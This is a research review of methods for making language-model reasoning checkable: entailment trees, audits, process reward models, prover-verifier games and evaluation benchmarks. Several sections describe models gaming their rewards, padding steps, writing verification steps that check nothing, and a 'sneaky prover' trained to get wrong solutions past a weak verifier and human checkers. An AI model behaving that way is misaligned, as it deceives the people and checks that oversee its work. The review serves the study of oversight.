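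The team then trained small classifiers to imitate GPT-4's ratings and used them to filter steps in a search program, TreeWise. Like Entailer, TreeWise works backwards, but every leaf must follow from a document in a collection such as WorldTree or Wikipedia. With WorldTree as the source, the new filter raised TreeWise's accuracy on EntailmentBank questions from 72.8 to 79.2 percent. A system that used the same kind of classifier to choose among trees written in one pass reached 68.7 percent. The score for the weakest step in TreeWise's trees also rose, from 71.6 to 75.2, but GPT-4 did the scoring, so part of that gain may only reflect the filter's training on GPT-4's ratings. On HotpotQA, TreeWise did only slightly better than one-pass trees, with 51.3 percent of answers correct compared with 48.5 percent.

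### What the design can guarantee

Entailer always picks the answer option with the highest-scoring proof. Its choice depends only on the proof trees and their scores, so they are a faithful account of how it chose, a property called *faithfulness by construction*. This holds even for the bad strawberry proof, because that proof did determine the answer. Tafjord and colleagues also use "faithful" to mean that the answer follows from the reasoning, which is closer to validity, and the design can't guarantee that.

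The guarantee applies only to the program that compares proofs. A neural network supplies the scores, and the tree doesn't show how the network computed them. If the network rates "A belt buckle is made of metal" highly because those words often occur together, a reader can't tell that from the tree. A complete explanation would also include the losing trees and all the scores, because an option can win with a mediocre proof if the other options' proofs are worse.

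A system can easily lose the guarantee if it has another way to reach an answer. Tafjord and colleagues tried a version that chose either the direct answer or the answer with the best proof, whichever had the higher confidence score. Its choice differed from the answer with the best proof for 16.8 percent of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2 percent of QuaRTz questions. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so there was little reason to give up the guarantee.

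In some later systems, the answer depends on the tree. *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that turns each possible answer into a statement and divides it into smaller statements. The method checks these against parts of the video and works back up the tree to an answer. A person can then compare a disputed leaf with the footage, which isn't possible when a leaf comes only from a model's memory.

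Other systems tie the answer less closely to the tree. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had GPT-3.5 build trees for questions about text, tables and images, without giving it the answer. The trees often had the wrong leaves or structure. A second model received the question and the tree as text and produced the answer, but nothing required it to use the tree.

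The interface in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) shows a language model's reasoning as a tree that users can edit. For each paragraph of the response, a model picks the piece of reasoning that most strongly supports it. This link may help a reader find relevant reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the paragraph, because it is a judgement about two finished texts.

### Trees from recent language models

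Recent models rarely have trouble with the format. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a language model lists its claims and names the premises or earlier claims that support each one. A program checks that every cited support exists and that no claim ultimately supports itself. After the model had one chance to fix errors, only 2 of 4,085 outputs were still malformed. However, the model writes its verdict (true, false or uncertain) separately from the tree, so the verdict may not follow from the tree even if the tree passes every structural check.

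The content of individual steps is less reliable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models often recognize what follows from the premises but name the wrong rule. In one very simple problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to infer "if B, then A" from the fact that B holds exactly when A does, but it cited the rule that gives "if A, then B". The conclusion was right, so checking it alone would not reveal the mistake, and the researchers' proof checker was too lenient to catch it.

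Reconstructing an argument from a scientific paper is much harder than explaining a school science answer. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications*, along with points from the abstracts of the papers they cite. The models had to arrange the argument as a tree, supply unstated premises and label each step as deduction, induction (generalizing from cases) or abduction (inferring an explanation for an observation). A script sent trees with structural faults back for repair.

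The share of valid steps ranged from 15.8 percent for GPT-4o to 41.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking. Li and colleagues also measured how many of the paper's main concepts appeared in valid steps. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 69.7 percent, but only 24.2 percent of its steps were valid. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering the argument and producing valid steps. The results for some of the stronger models fit that description, but GPT-4o scored lowest on both measures.

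These figures partly reflect the labelling rules, because a step with an incompatible pair of labels counts as wrong even if its conclusion follows. Three language models judged the remaining steps by majority vote and agreed with human annotators more than 88 percent of the time. All three were also among the ten models tested.

Automatic judges can do well on more controlled material. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) compares ways of detecting unsound steps in trees of claims, using GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. On one set of trees, the paper's method, ARES, reached an F1 of 0.94 and asking the model to judge the steps directly reached 0.88, though the reported margins of error overlap. ARES had a clearer advantage on deeper trees, where a conclusion depends on a longer series of earlier steps.

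## Prompting and training language models to write checkable steps

Researchers designed or trained the tree-building systems for one output format. A general language model will write out its reasoning in ordinary prose when prompted, which takes far less work. To make this prose easier to check, researchers have changed the prompt, the format of the steps and the rewards used in training. The checker in their experiments is a program, a small language model or a person, and reasoning that is easy for one of these to check may be hard for the others.

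### Asking for steps in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. Li and Du (2023) recount in *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning* that Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. Kojima and colleagues then found that an instruction to think step by step could replace the examples.

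The examples also control what a step looks like. Li and Du's examples for GPT-3.5 write the reasoning as short sentences that each state one relation, so a reader can look up each sentence separately. In one example, Princess Anne was the daughter of Prince Jean, and Prince Jean was the youngest child of Prince Robert, so Prince Robert is her paternal grandfather.

Li and Du also had GPT-3.5 extract triples from the source paragraphs and added these to the prompt. Answer F1 rose from 73.3 to 78.5 on 500 HotpotQA questions and from 53.2 to 60.1 on 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. However, a list of entity pairs without relations gave about half of that improvement. The triples can contain mistakes because a language model extracted them, so someone still has to compare them with the paragraphs, although Li and Du describe them as strictly grounded in the text.

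The order of the reasoning and the answer also matters, because a language model generates each piece of its output based on the text so far. Reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then it may not. The order affects faithfulness much more than checkability, since a reader can check the dates of the two town halls wherever they appear. But a model that explains its answer afterwards is in the same position as the RC-QED workers, who knew the answer and sometimes forced a chain of facts to reach it.

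*Question decomposition* goes further by turning each step into a separate question. For the question about James Miller's wife, the model first writes a question about who she was, then one about her nationality. Each answer is a short, checkable claim. If the model answers each question in a fresh session that doesn't include the original question, it also can't use the original wording to guess. But the model can write the wrong questions, especially when the original wording doesn't indicate the steps, as in the question about the suit of armor.

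### Steps that a program can audit

Prose steps are hard for a program to check because it first has to work out what each step is supposed to do. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, had models write steps that look like lines of computer code. Each step has a name from a short list, and states its inputs and output. Their main task is to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. An invented trace, much simpler than theirs, might look like this:

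```
analyze_input(task) → ["1 point if age over 65", "1 point if pulse over 100"]
get_data(notes, "age") → 71
evaluate_rule("1 point if age over 65", 71) → 1
accumulate_score([1]) → 1
```

The first line lists two rules, but only one is evaluated later. A program can detect this by counting, without any medical knowledge. Leng and colleagues call such a check an *audit*. But the program doesn't carry out the steps. The language model writes every output itself, so the age could still be wrong.

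The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use this format and tested it on calculations that follow a list of rules or apply a formula.

| Audit | Traces that fail | Right answers among failures | Right answers among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

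On the rule-based task, answers that fail the audit are more likely to be wrong, but more than half of those that pass are wrong too. These figures imply that the audit of the addition flags roughly a quarter of the wrong answers and an eighth of the right ones. On formulas, failing the arithmetic audit has no apparent connection with wrong answers. One reason is that the task accepts answers close to the correct number, while the audit requires exact equality.

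The audits gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model that the team only prompted to use the format. Claude was right 42.5 percent of the time when it evaluated every rule once and 18.3 percent of the time when it didn't.

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no hand-written checks. It uses only the sequence of step names and flags sequences that are unusual for the task. On rules, the trained model got 57 percent of answers right in the most typical third of its traces and 32 percent in the least typical third. Claude did better in the least typical third, although that difference could be due to chance. An unusual sequence may be a reason to look more closely, but a model can follow the usual sequence and still get every value wrong.

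The format didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks. The model scored 43.2 percent on the rule-based calculations and 83.6 percent on formulas, while a model trained in much the same way to reason in prose scored 38.4 and 75.9 percent. The two models learned from somewhat different examples, so the format may not explain the whole gain.

Similar formats can make a model cite its evidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), each step is a single claim with a list of the passages that support it. A separate verifier labels each claim as entailed by the text, contradicted by it, absent from it or impossible to verify. A program then derives the answer using only the verified claims. To test whether a citation matters, the method hides the cited passages and has the verifier judge the claim again.

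The test compares the information needed to justify the model's confidence with the information the cited text supplies, both measured in bits. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident in a claim, and the verifier gives the claim a probability of 60 percent with the cited text and 50 percent without it. Raising the probability from 50 to 95 percent takes 0.71 bits, but the cited text supplies only 0.03 bits, so the citation is far too weak to justify the model's confidence. The test depends on a good verifier, since one that has already learned the fact may give the claim the same probability with or without the cited text.

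*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a narrower check for answers to questions about financial reports. The check tests the intermediate arithmetic and where the citations come from. It doesn't require the correct answer, so it can run while the system is in use.

### Rewarding the answer or each step

Leng and colleagues give an example of a trace that reaches the right score despite using the wrong patient measurement for one rule, skipping another rule and not checking the units for a third. Training that rewards only correct answers would reinforce these errors. It can also change how much a model relies on its written steps, which researchers can test by altering the steps.

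The alternative is to reward each step, known as *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which uses only the final result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two on competition mathematics. One of their problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A solution begins:

1. Call the numerator x.
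2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. Therefore x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).

People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. They knew the correct final answer but were not shown a worked solution, so that they would accept other ways of reaching it. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of the test questions. The training data contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

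Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. It multiplies the probabilities to score a whole solution:

score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × …

If a solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the score is their product, 0.29, and a reader can see that the third step is the problem. A reward model trained on outcomes gives only the overall score.

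Each reward model then chose the solution it rated highest from many written by another model based on GPT-4. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model's and 61.3 percent for the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the team ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers and changing only the type of feedback. Process supervision still performed better. Outcome labels also worked better when the large model assigned them than when a program compared final answers, because the program accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

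The experiment shows that step labels help a model choose between solutions. Lightman and colleagues never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether step labels also lead a model to write better steps. They expect process supervision to encourage reasoning that people can follow, but they tested only how often the selected answer was right. They also cite earlier work by Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which process and outcome supervision led to similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

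Human labels are expensive, so researchers have since looked for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge model only for predicting whether a final answer is right. A judge that examines the steps first should predict better, so the reward should strengthen its checking. But this reward does little to train the judge to catch a bad step that happens to lead to a right answer, such as the skipped rule in the medical example.

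### Training against a small verifier

Process supervision needs someone to judge the steps. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to get clear steps using only problems with known answers. They use *legibility* to mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check, and they trained models on grade-school mathematics in a game with three roles:

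- The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The *verifier*, a much smaller model, tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The provers are the same language model with two different prompts. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Kirchner and colleagues use a weak verifier to stand in for people who may one day have to check the work of more capable systems.

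In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (*completeness*), while no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (*soundness*). The researchers proved that these conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as possible. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, which real training does not guarantee.

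The training repeats the following loop:

1. Train a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and the provers of all previous rounds.
2. Train a new prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems, giving it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
3. When the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, end the round and use the new solutions to train the next verifier.

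A solution's reward depends on how its score compares with those of other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four attempts scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2. In the helpful role, the first attempt gets 4 − 2 = 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. The last two each get −1 even if they are right, because they score below average. The sneaky role reverses the signs for the first two attempts.

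This reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics.

A comparison model was rewarded only for correct answers during training. Its solutions got longer, and it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training its text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

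The human checkers were 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The researchers excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the answer-only model, but faster and more accurate at judging those from the helpful prover. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which was much worse at mathematics.

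The prover-verifier game therefore preserved legibility while accuracy improved, but it limited that improvement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the model rewarded only for correct answers. This loss is called the *legibility tax*.

These results are the best evidence here that training against a small model can help people, but they don't show that people could check answers beyond their own ability, because most adults can solve grade-school problems themselves if they have enough time. The benefit also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten times smaller, while a verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but solutions that were hard to read.

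The sneaky prover may also get better at misleading people. In a pilot, ten contractors with a minute per solution judged its solutions from later rounds less accurately than those from earlier rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

One of the sneaky solutions shows how checkers can differ in the errors they catch. In the problem, two people split the cost of painting three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each person pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person should pay $75. The small verifier gave this solution a high score, and a hurried person might also miss the error, but checking the division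 with a calculator would reveal it.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem without restrictions on how it does so, and training another to turn its work into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026, though with old and small models. They first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, to get correct answers, then trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's work for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, while a "sneaky" translator argued for wrong answers.

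| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it measures only whether the final answers agree. The translator's instructions include the solver's answer, which the translator mostly has to copy, so the unchanged accuracy is unsurprising.

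The low score for the ordinary game probably overstates the tax, because the prover in that game had to write the finished solution straight away, while the solver could work through the problem first. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the loss.

It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because no people took part in the test. Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally become shorter and more structured, but one of their printed examples is worse for a reader after training. The problem is to find the total number of books lent by a library that lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator gives 42 and 126, leaves out the addition, and writes "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and writes 126 as the answer.

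The steps no longer help a reader choose between the two answers. An early, wordy translation included the addition. This one example shows that shorter text isn't always easier to check, but not how common such omissions are. A verifier may be able to add the numbers itself and so not need the missing step.

The translator writes after the solver has answered, so it can only justify the answer. Researchers have also tested rewritten explanations on readers.

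### Rewarding separate steps in chart questions

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, rewarded a model for its steps in answering questions about charts. Their system, Chart-RVR, has to name the chart type, copy the chart's data into a table and then write the steps that lead to the answer. If an answer is wrong, a user can try to find out whether the model misread the chart or miscalculated.

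The training reward adds up six parts:

reward = format + length + answer + chart type + table + steps

A program scores each part. It compares the chart type and table with references, many of which come from a much larger model. For the steps, it uses a small language model to turn sentences into vectors and measures how similar they are to a reference explanation, which the larger model wrote after being given the answer. It scores the first three steps separately and the rest together. A correct answer earns one point, and the steps can earn up to two. The reward for steps doesn't test whether they are true, and a sentence with one wrong number may still be very similar to the reference.

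To evaluate the result, two other models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Next-72B, rated the reasoning on a five-point scale for *process verifiability*. A score of 5 means that every step is separate and states its values and operations, so a reader could recheck it. A 3 means that some steps do this while others are vague or combine several actions, and a 1 means a block of text with no separable steps. The instructions tell the judge to ignore whether the final answer is right. A second scale rates whether each step refers to an identifiable part of the chart. GPT-4o gave these average scores:

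| Method | Separate, checkable steps | Steps tied to the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 2.41 | 2.18 |
| Training to imitate reference explanations | 3.12 | 2.96 |
| Rewards without the part for steps | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| Chart-RVR | 4.36 | 4.28 |

LLaVA's scores were similar. On five of six question sets, Chart-RVR also answered more accurately than the same base model did without explanations. On EvoChart, which has unusual charts unlike those in the model's training data, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 53.4 percent.

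The content of the steps improved less consistently than their form. On EvoChart, the share of numbers in the steps that matched nothing in the reference table fell from 31 to 18 percent. But Chart-RVR copied the tables less accurately than the untrained model on four of the five sets tested. On EvoChart, its table error rose from 0.99 before training to 1.22, on a scale from 0 to 2. Sinha and colleagues emphasize the improvement over imitation training, which had an error of 1.28. A table makes errors easier to locate, but a user who trusts Chart-RVR's table without looking at the chart could be worse off.

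The human study in this paper is very small, although the paper refers to a more complete one elsewhere. Five volunteers compared explanations for five charts that all three methods had answered correctly. For four of the charts, most volunteers preferred Chart-RVR's explanation. They chose the explanation they liked best, which is different from finding an error.

### Steps that only look checkable

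Rewarding checkable steps in practice means rewarding whatever the checker measures. Sinha and colleagues saw a crude case of this early in training, when some models responded to a reward for longer reasoning by adding blank lines or repeating the same step. The team then gave partial credit for moderate lengths and no length credit for long runs of blank lines.

The model trained to imitate explanations produced a more misleading case. The instructions for generating those explanations required a final step to verify the answer, and the model learned to write this step without verifying anything. On a chart of indium prices, it mistook the United States, which had the highest price, for the largest producer, "confirmed" the mistake, and ended with "VERIFY the final answer is correct for no hallucinations". The correct answer was China. In another case, the model read 14 percent from a chart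 instead of 21, and its later checks repeated the wrong value.

Kirchner and colleagues tested what happens when a prover is rewarded only for a high score from the verifier, not for correct answers. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. By then, the prover had learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly but that were mostly wrong. Training new verifiers on these solutions generally made them less likely to give high scores to wrong solutions. Human checkers showed no significant improvement from round to round, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

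This is a risk with any learned judge. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased and poorly calibrated, and that a model can learn to exploit them, while a reward for the final answer is more reliable but doesn't show which steps were useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the judge with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types. Fluent writing doesn't affect this check, but the check can miss a wrong value that has the right type.

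Leng and colleagues suggest that their audits could help train future reward models. So far they have used the audits only to inspect finished traces, so the model was not rewarded for passing them. If the audit that counts rule evaluations became a reward, the easiest way to earn it would be to write an `evaluate_rule` line for every rule, whether or not the patient data in each line was right.

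## Automatic scores compared with expert ratings

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers usually score explanations with a program. These scores are useful only if they agree with how experts would rate the same explanations. Several groups have tested this and found that the agreement is often poor.

### Ranking facts against a single reference

A series of public competitions used WorldTree's expert-written explanations of school science answers as the reference. *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) reports on the first. Each system received a question with its correct answer and had to rank all 4,950 facts in the collection, ideally with the reference facts at the top.

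One question asks which process turned an ice cube on a plate in the sun into water. The answer is melting, and the reference explanation has 11 facts. A baseline that matches words put them at positions 1, 7, 18, 53, 102, 384, 408, 858, 860, 3778 and 3956. *Average precision* takes, at each of these positions, the share of facts so far that are in the reference, and then averages the shares:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/7 + 3/18 + … + 11/3956) / 11 = 0.149

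The mean over all test questions was 0.296 for the baseline and 0.563 for the winning system.

The baseline loses points for some reasonable choices. Its fourth fact, that melting happens when solids are heated above their melting point, would help most readers, but it isn't in the reference. The reference does include "heat means heat energy", which connects facts that use different words. Jansen and Ustalov expect most people to find such facts excessive, yet a system loses points for ranking them low.

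They also rated by hand the facts that each system had placed in its top 20 for 14 questions. Of the winner's facts, 20 percent were in the reference and another 19 percent were highly relevant but missing from it. When only reference facts counted, the winner had the best top ten, with 34 percent compared with 31 and 29 percent for its closest rivals. When highly relevant facts also counted, it came third, with 51 percent compared with 52 and 55 percent. Fourteen questions are too few to tell which system was best, but the order evidently depends on how complete the reference is.

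*TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) replaced the yes-or-no reference with about 250,000 graded ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, and changed the measure to *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG). Each fact earns credit according to its rating, with less credit further down the list, and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order. The competition's winner scored 0.820, and a word-matching baseline scored 0.501.

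The rise from 0.56 to 0.82 is weak evidence of how much the systems improved, because the two scores use different measures. One model, TFR-BERT, scored 0.49 by mean average precision against the original references and 0.81 by NDCG with the graded ratings.

### What science teachers considered relevant

The ratings came from the project described in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*. Jansen, Smith and colleagues hired three science teachers, each with 8 to 20 years of experience. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million judgements, so the team used two language models to shortlist facts for each question, then added any missing reference facts. Two teachers independently rated each of the 126,000 shortlisted facts as core, important, extra detail or irrelevant.

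The teachers considered 98.5 percent of the reference facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts that were not in the references, about 18 per question. Of these, 43,600 were important or core, twice the total number of facts in the references.

These counts are somewhat generous. The two teachers chose the same category only 61 percent of the time (kappa 0.46), and the team averaged their ratings and rounded up. A fact that one teacher called irrelevant and the other called extra detail therefore counts as relevant.

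With so many relevant facts available, a good explanation can easily take a different route from the reference. One question asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference, slightly reworded, has four facts:

- Trees are plants.
- Plants have roots.
- Plant roots inhibit soil erosion.
- Taking away an inhibitor allows the process to happen.

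A model gave five others:

- Soil erosion is the movement of soil by wind or water.
- Tree roots reduce soil erosion.
- More deforestation leads to more soil erosion.
- People have cut down the trees in a deforested area.
- To clear a forest is to cut down its trees.

The model's explanation is at least as clear as the reference, but the two share no facts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0. If another system copied the reference but omitted the third fact, its precision would be 3/3 and its recall 3/4, giving an F1 of 0.86, although the explanation would no longer mention soil erosion.

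The team compared automatic scores with manual ratings on 50 questions to see how far the automatic scores understate the quality of whole explanations. They tested three models that each gave about eight facts per explanation: a text generator based on T5, TFR-BERT (using its top eight facts), and a system that fills in schemas, which are templates of related facts. The automatic relevance score is the share of facts that the teachers had rated above irrelevant. The automatic measure counts an explanation as complete only if it includes every reference fact that the teachers had rated important or core. In the manual ratings, an explanation is complete if its facts lead from question to answer without a significant gap.

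| Model | Relevant facts: automatic | Relevant facts: by hand | Complete explanations: automatic | Complete explanations: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 generator | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Schemas | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

The automatic scores understated relevance by up to 29 points and completeness by up to 36, even with the teachers' ratings. The schemas also scored much higher than the T5 generator on the automatic measures, but the two were about equal when judged by hand. The percentages are rough because they are based on 50 questions. One of the researchers judged completeness, though a teacher who checked those judgements agreed with 89 percent of them.

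Facts that no teacher had rated counted as irrelevant, and there were about two of them per explanation. This probably affected the models unequally, because the language models that picked the shortlists also helped choose facts for TFR-BERT and the schemas. The T5 generator worked without them, so more of its facts may have been unrated.

On the ranking task, a model based on RoBERTa beat TFR-BERT by 0.57 to 0.49 with the original references, but TFR-BERT led by 0.63 to 0.61 when the team counted every important or core fact as correct. Part of this reversal may reflect the training data, because the team had trained TFR-BERT on the teachers' ratings and the other model on the references.

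More reference explanations would help in scoring short explanations, so R4C has three per question and matches their steps flexibly. Jansen's team doubts this can work for explanations with six or more facts, because people can put such explanations together in too many ways.

One alternative is to have models choose between reasons instead of writing them. In *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) had crowd workers explain why each option of an exam question was right or wrong, then turned these reasons into 3,003 multiple-choice questions. The best models of the time answered 80 percent of the original questions correctly but only 66 percent of the questions about reasons, where people scored 83 percent. This method avoids comparing texts, but it tests whether a model recognizes someone else's reason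 and doesn't measure the quality of the model's own explanation.

### Scores that need no reference

Researchers have also tried to score an explanation by examining only the explanation and the text it is about, much as FARM and LocA do for marked sentences. *ROSCOE*, from 2022, is a set of 18 scores, most of which can work this way. Several represent sentences as vectors and compare each step with the source:

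alignment of a step = (1 + highest cosine similarity to any source sentence) / 2

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If three steps have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their alignments are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and the average is 0.80. The paper calls this average "faithfulness", but it measures how closely the steps resemble the source, not whether they show how the model reached its answer.

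Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, instead tested whether each step is correct and whether it adds anything. For correctness, a classifier estimates whether the premises in a step entail its conclusion. For the second test, a language model estimates how much the step raises the probability of the answer:

information gain = log P(answer | steps so far) − log P(answer | steps before this one)

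If a step raises the probability of the model's answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is 1 bit. If it repeats an earlier step and the probability stays at 0.8, the gain is 0. The whole explanation gets the score of its worst step. Because the formula uses the model's answer even when it is wrong, a step that strongly supports a wrong answer scores highly.

Both teams used Somers' D, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well automatic scores agreed with human labels. If people rated one explanation above another, the automatic score puts the two in the same order with probability (1 + D)/2, counting ties as half.

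The scores did very well on explanations that researchers had deliberately damaged. On eQASC chains, *ROSCOE* reached a perfect 1.0 by catching every chain with a duplicated sentence. ReCEval reached 0.89 for invented content in entailment trees. Explanations written by language models were much harder to score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the correlation with experts' ratings of overall quality was 0.28 for the best *ROSCOE* score and 0.36 for ReCEval. On DROP, the figures were 0.20 and 0.22. ReCEval therefore ordered about 68 percent of pairs of explanations correctly on GSM8K and 61 percent on DROP, where guessing would get 50. Even these figures overstate how well the scores perform, since each is the best of several variants.

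The scores are also hard to turn into a pass mark. *ROSCOE* reports that a threshold suited to catching repetition in entailment trees would flag almost every eQASC chain, including the undamaged ones. With ReCEval, a rule that rejected any tree with at least one step of no positive information gain would reject 27 percent of the human-written entailment trees.

### Benchmarks with labelled steps

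A score for a whole explanation doesn't show which step is wrong, so two groups in 2024 collected human labels for individual steps. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built REVEAL from 1,002 answers that three language models gave to general-knowledge questions. The answers contain 3,360 steps, and five annotators judged each answer twice, once for logic and once for facts.

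The logic task assumes that all the stated facts are true. For example, one answer puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. This step is logically correct, although the figure for Texas is wrong. The other task compares each factual claim with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia.

Of the logical steps, 87.5 percent were correct, but only 43.8 percent of the factual steps had full support. Unsupported claims were not necessarily false. When the researchers checked 40 of them, 19 were false and 21 were true. The true ones often lacked support because the search had found the wrong paragraph or because a reader needed further knowledge to connect the paragraph to the claim.

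*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to mathematics problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first step with an error, if any. They didn't label later steps, because correct algebra applied to a wrong number is hard to classify. One problem asks for an angle between 0 and 180 degrees with the same cosine as 568 degrees. The solution correctly reduces 568 to 208 degrees, but the annotators marked its third step because it claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.

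Errors appeared in 3.5 percent of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH (competition problems) and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound steps on harder problems. These solutions came from models from 2024 and earlier, and the rates may differ for current ones.

Human labels are also imperfect. On REVEAL, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18 percent of answers with the least agreement. Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts label each solution and discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because no three experts agreed. A verifier's score on either benchmark therefore applies to the clearer cases.

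### Language models as judges

A *verifier* for these benchmarks can be a model trained for the purpose or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. On REVEAL, the best verifier for facts was a fairly small classifier trained to recognize entailment. Its F1, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 88.4, but it scored only 47.3 on logic. The best verifier for logic was PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, which scored 77.6.

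The prompted models were biased towards calling steps logically correct. Several had an F1 above 85 on correct steps but only about 33 to 47 on faulty ones, the ones a user most needs to find. The models did better when they judged steps separately. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it gave a single verdict on a whole explanation, and 76.4 when its verdicts on individual steps were combined.

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves every solution scores 0. The table compares two trained verifiers with two prompted OpenAI models from 2024.

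| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic step labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen model trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
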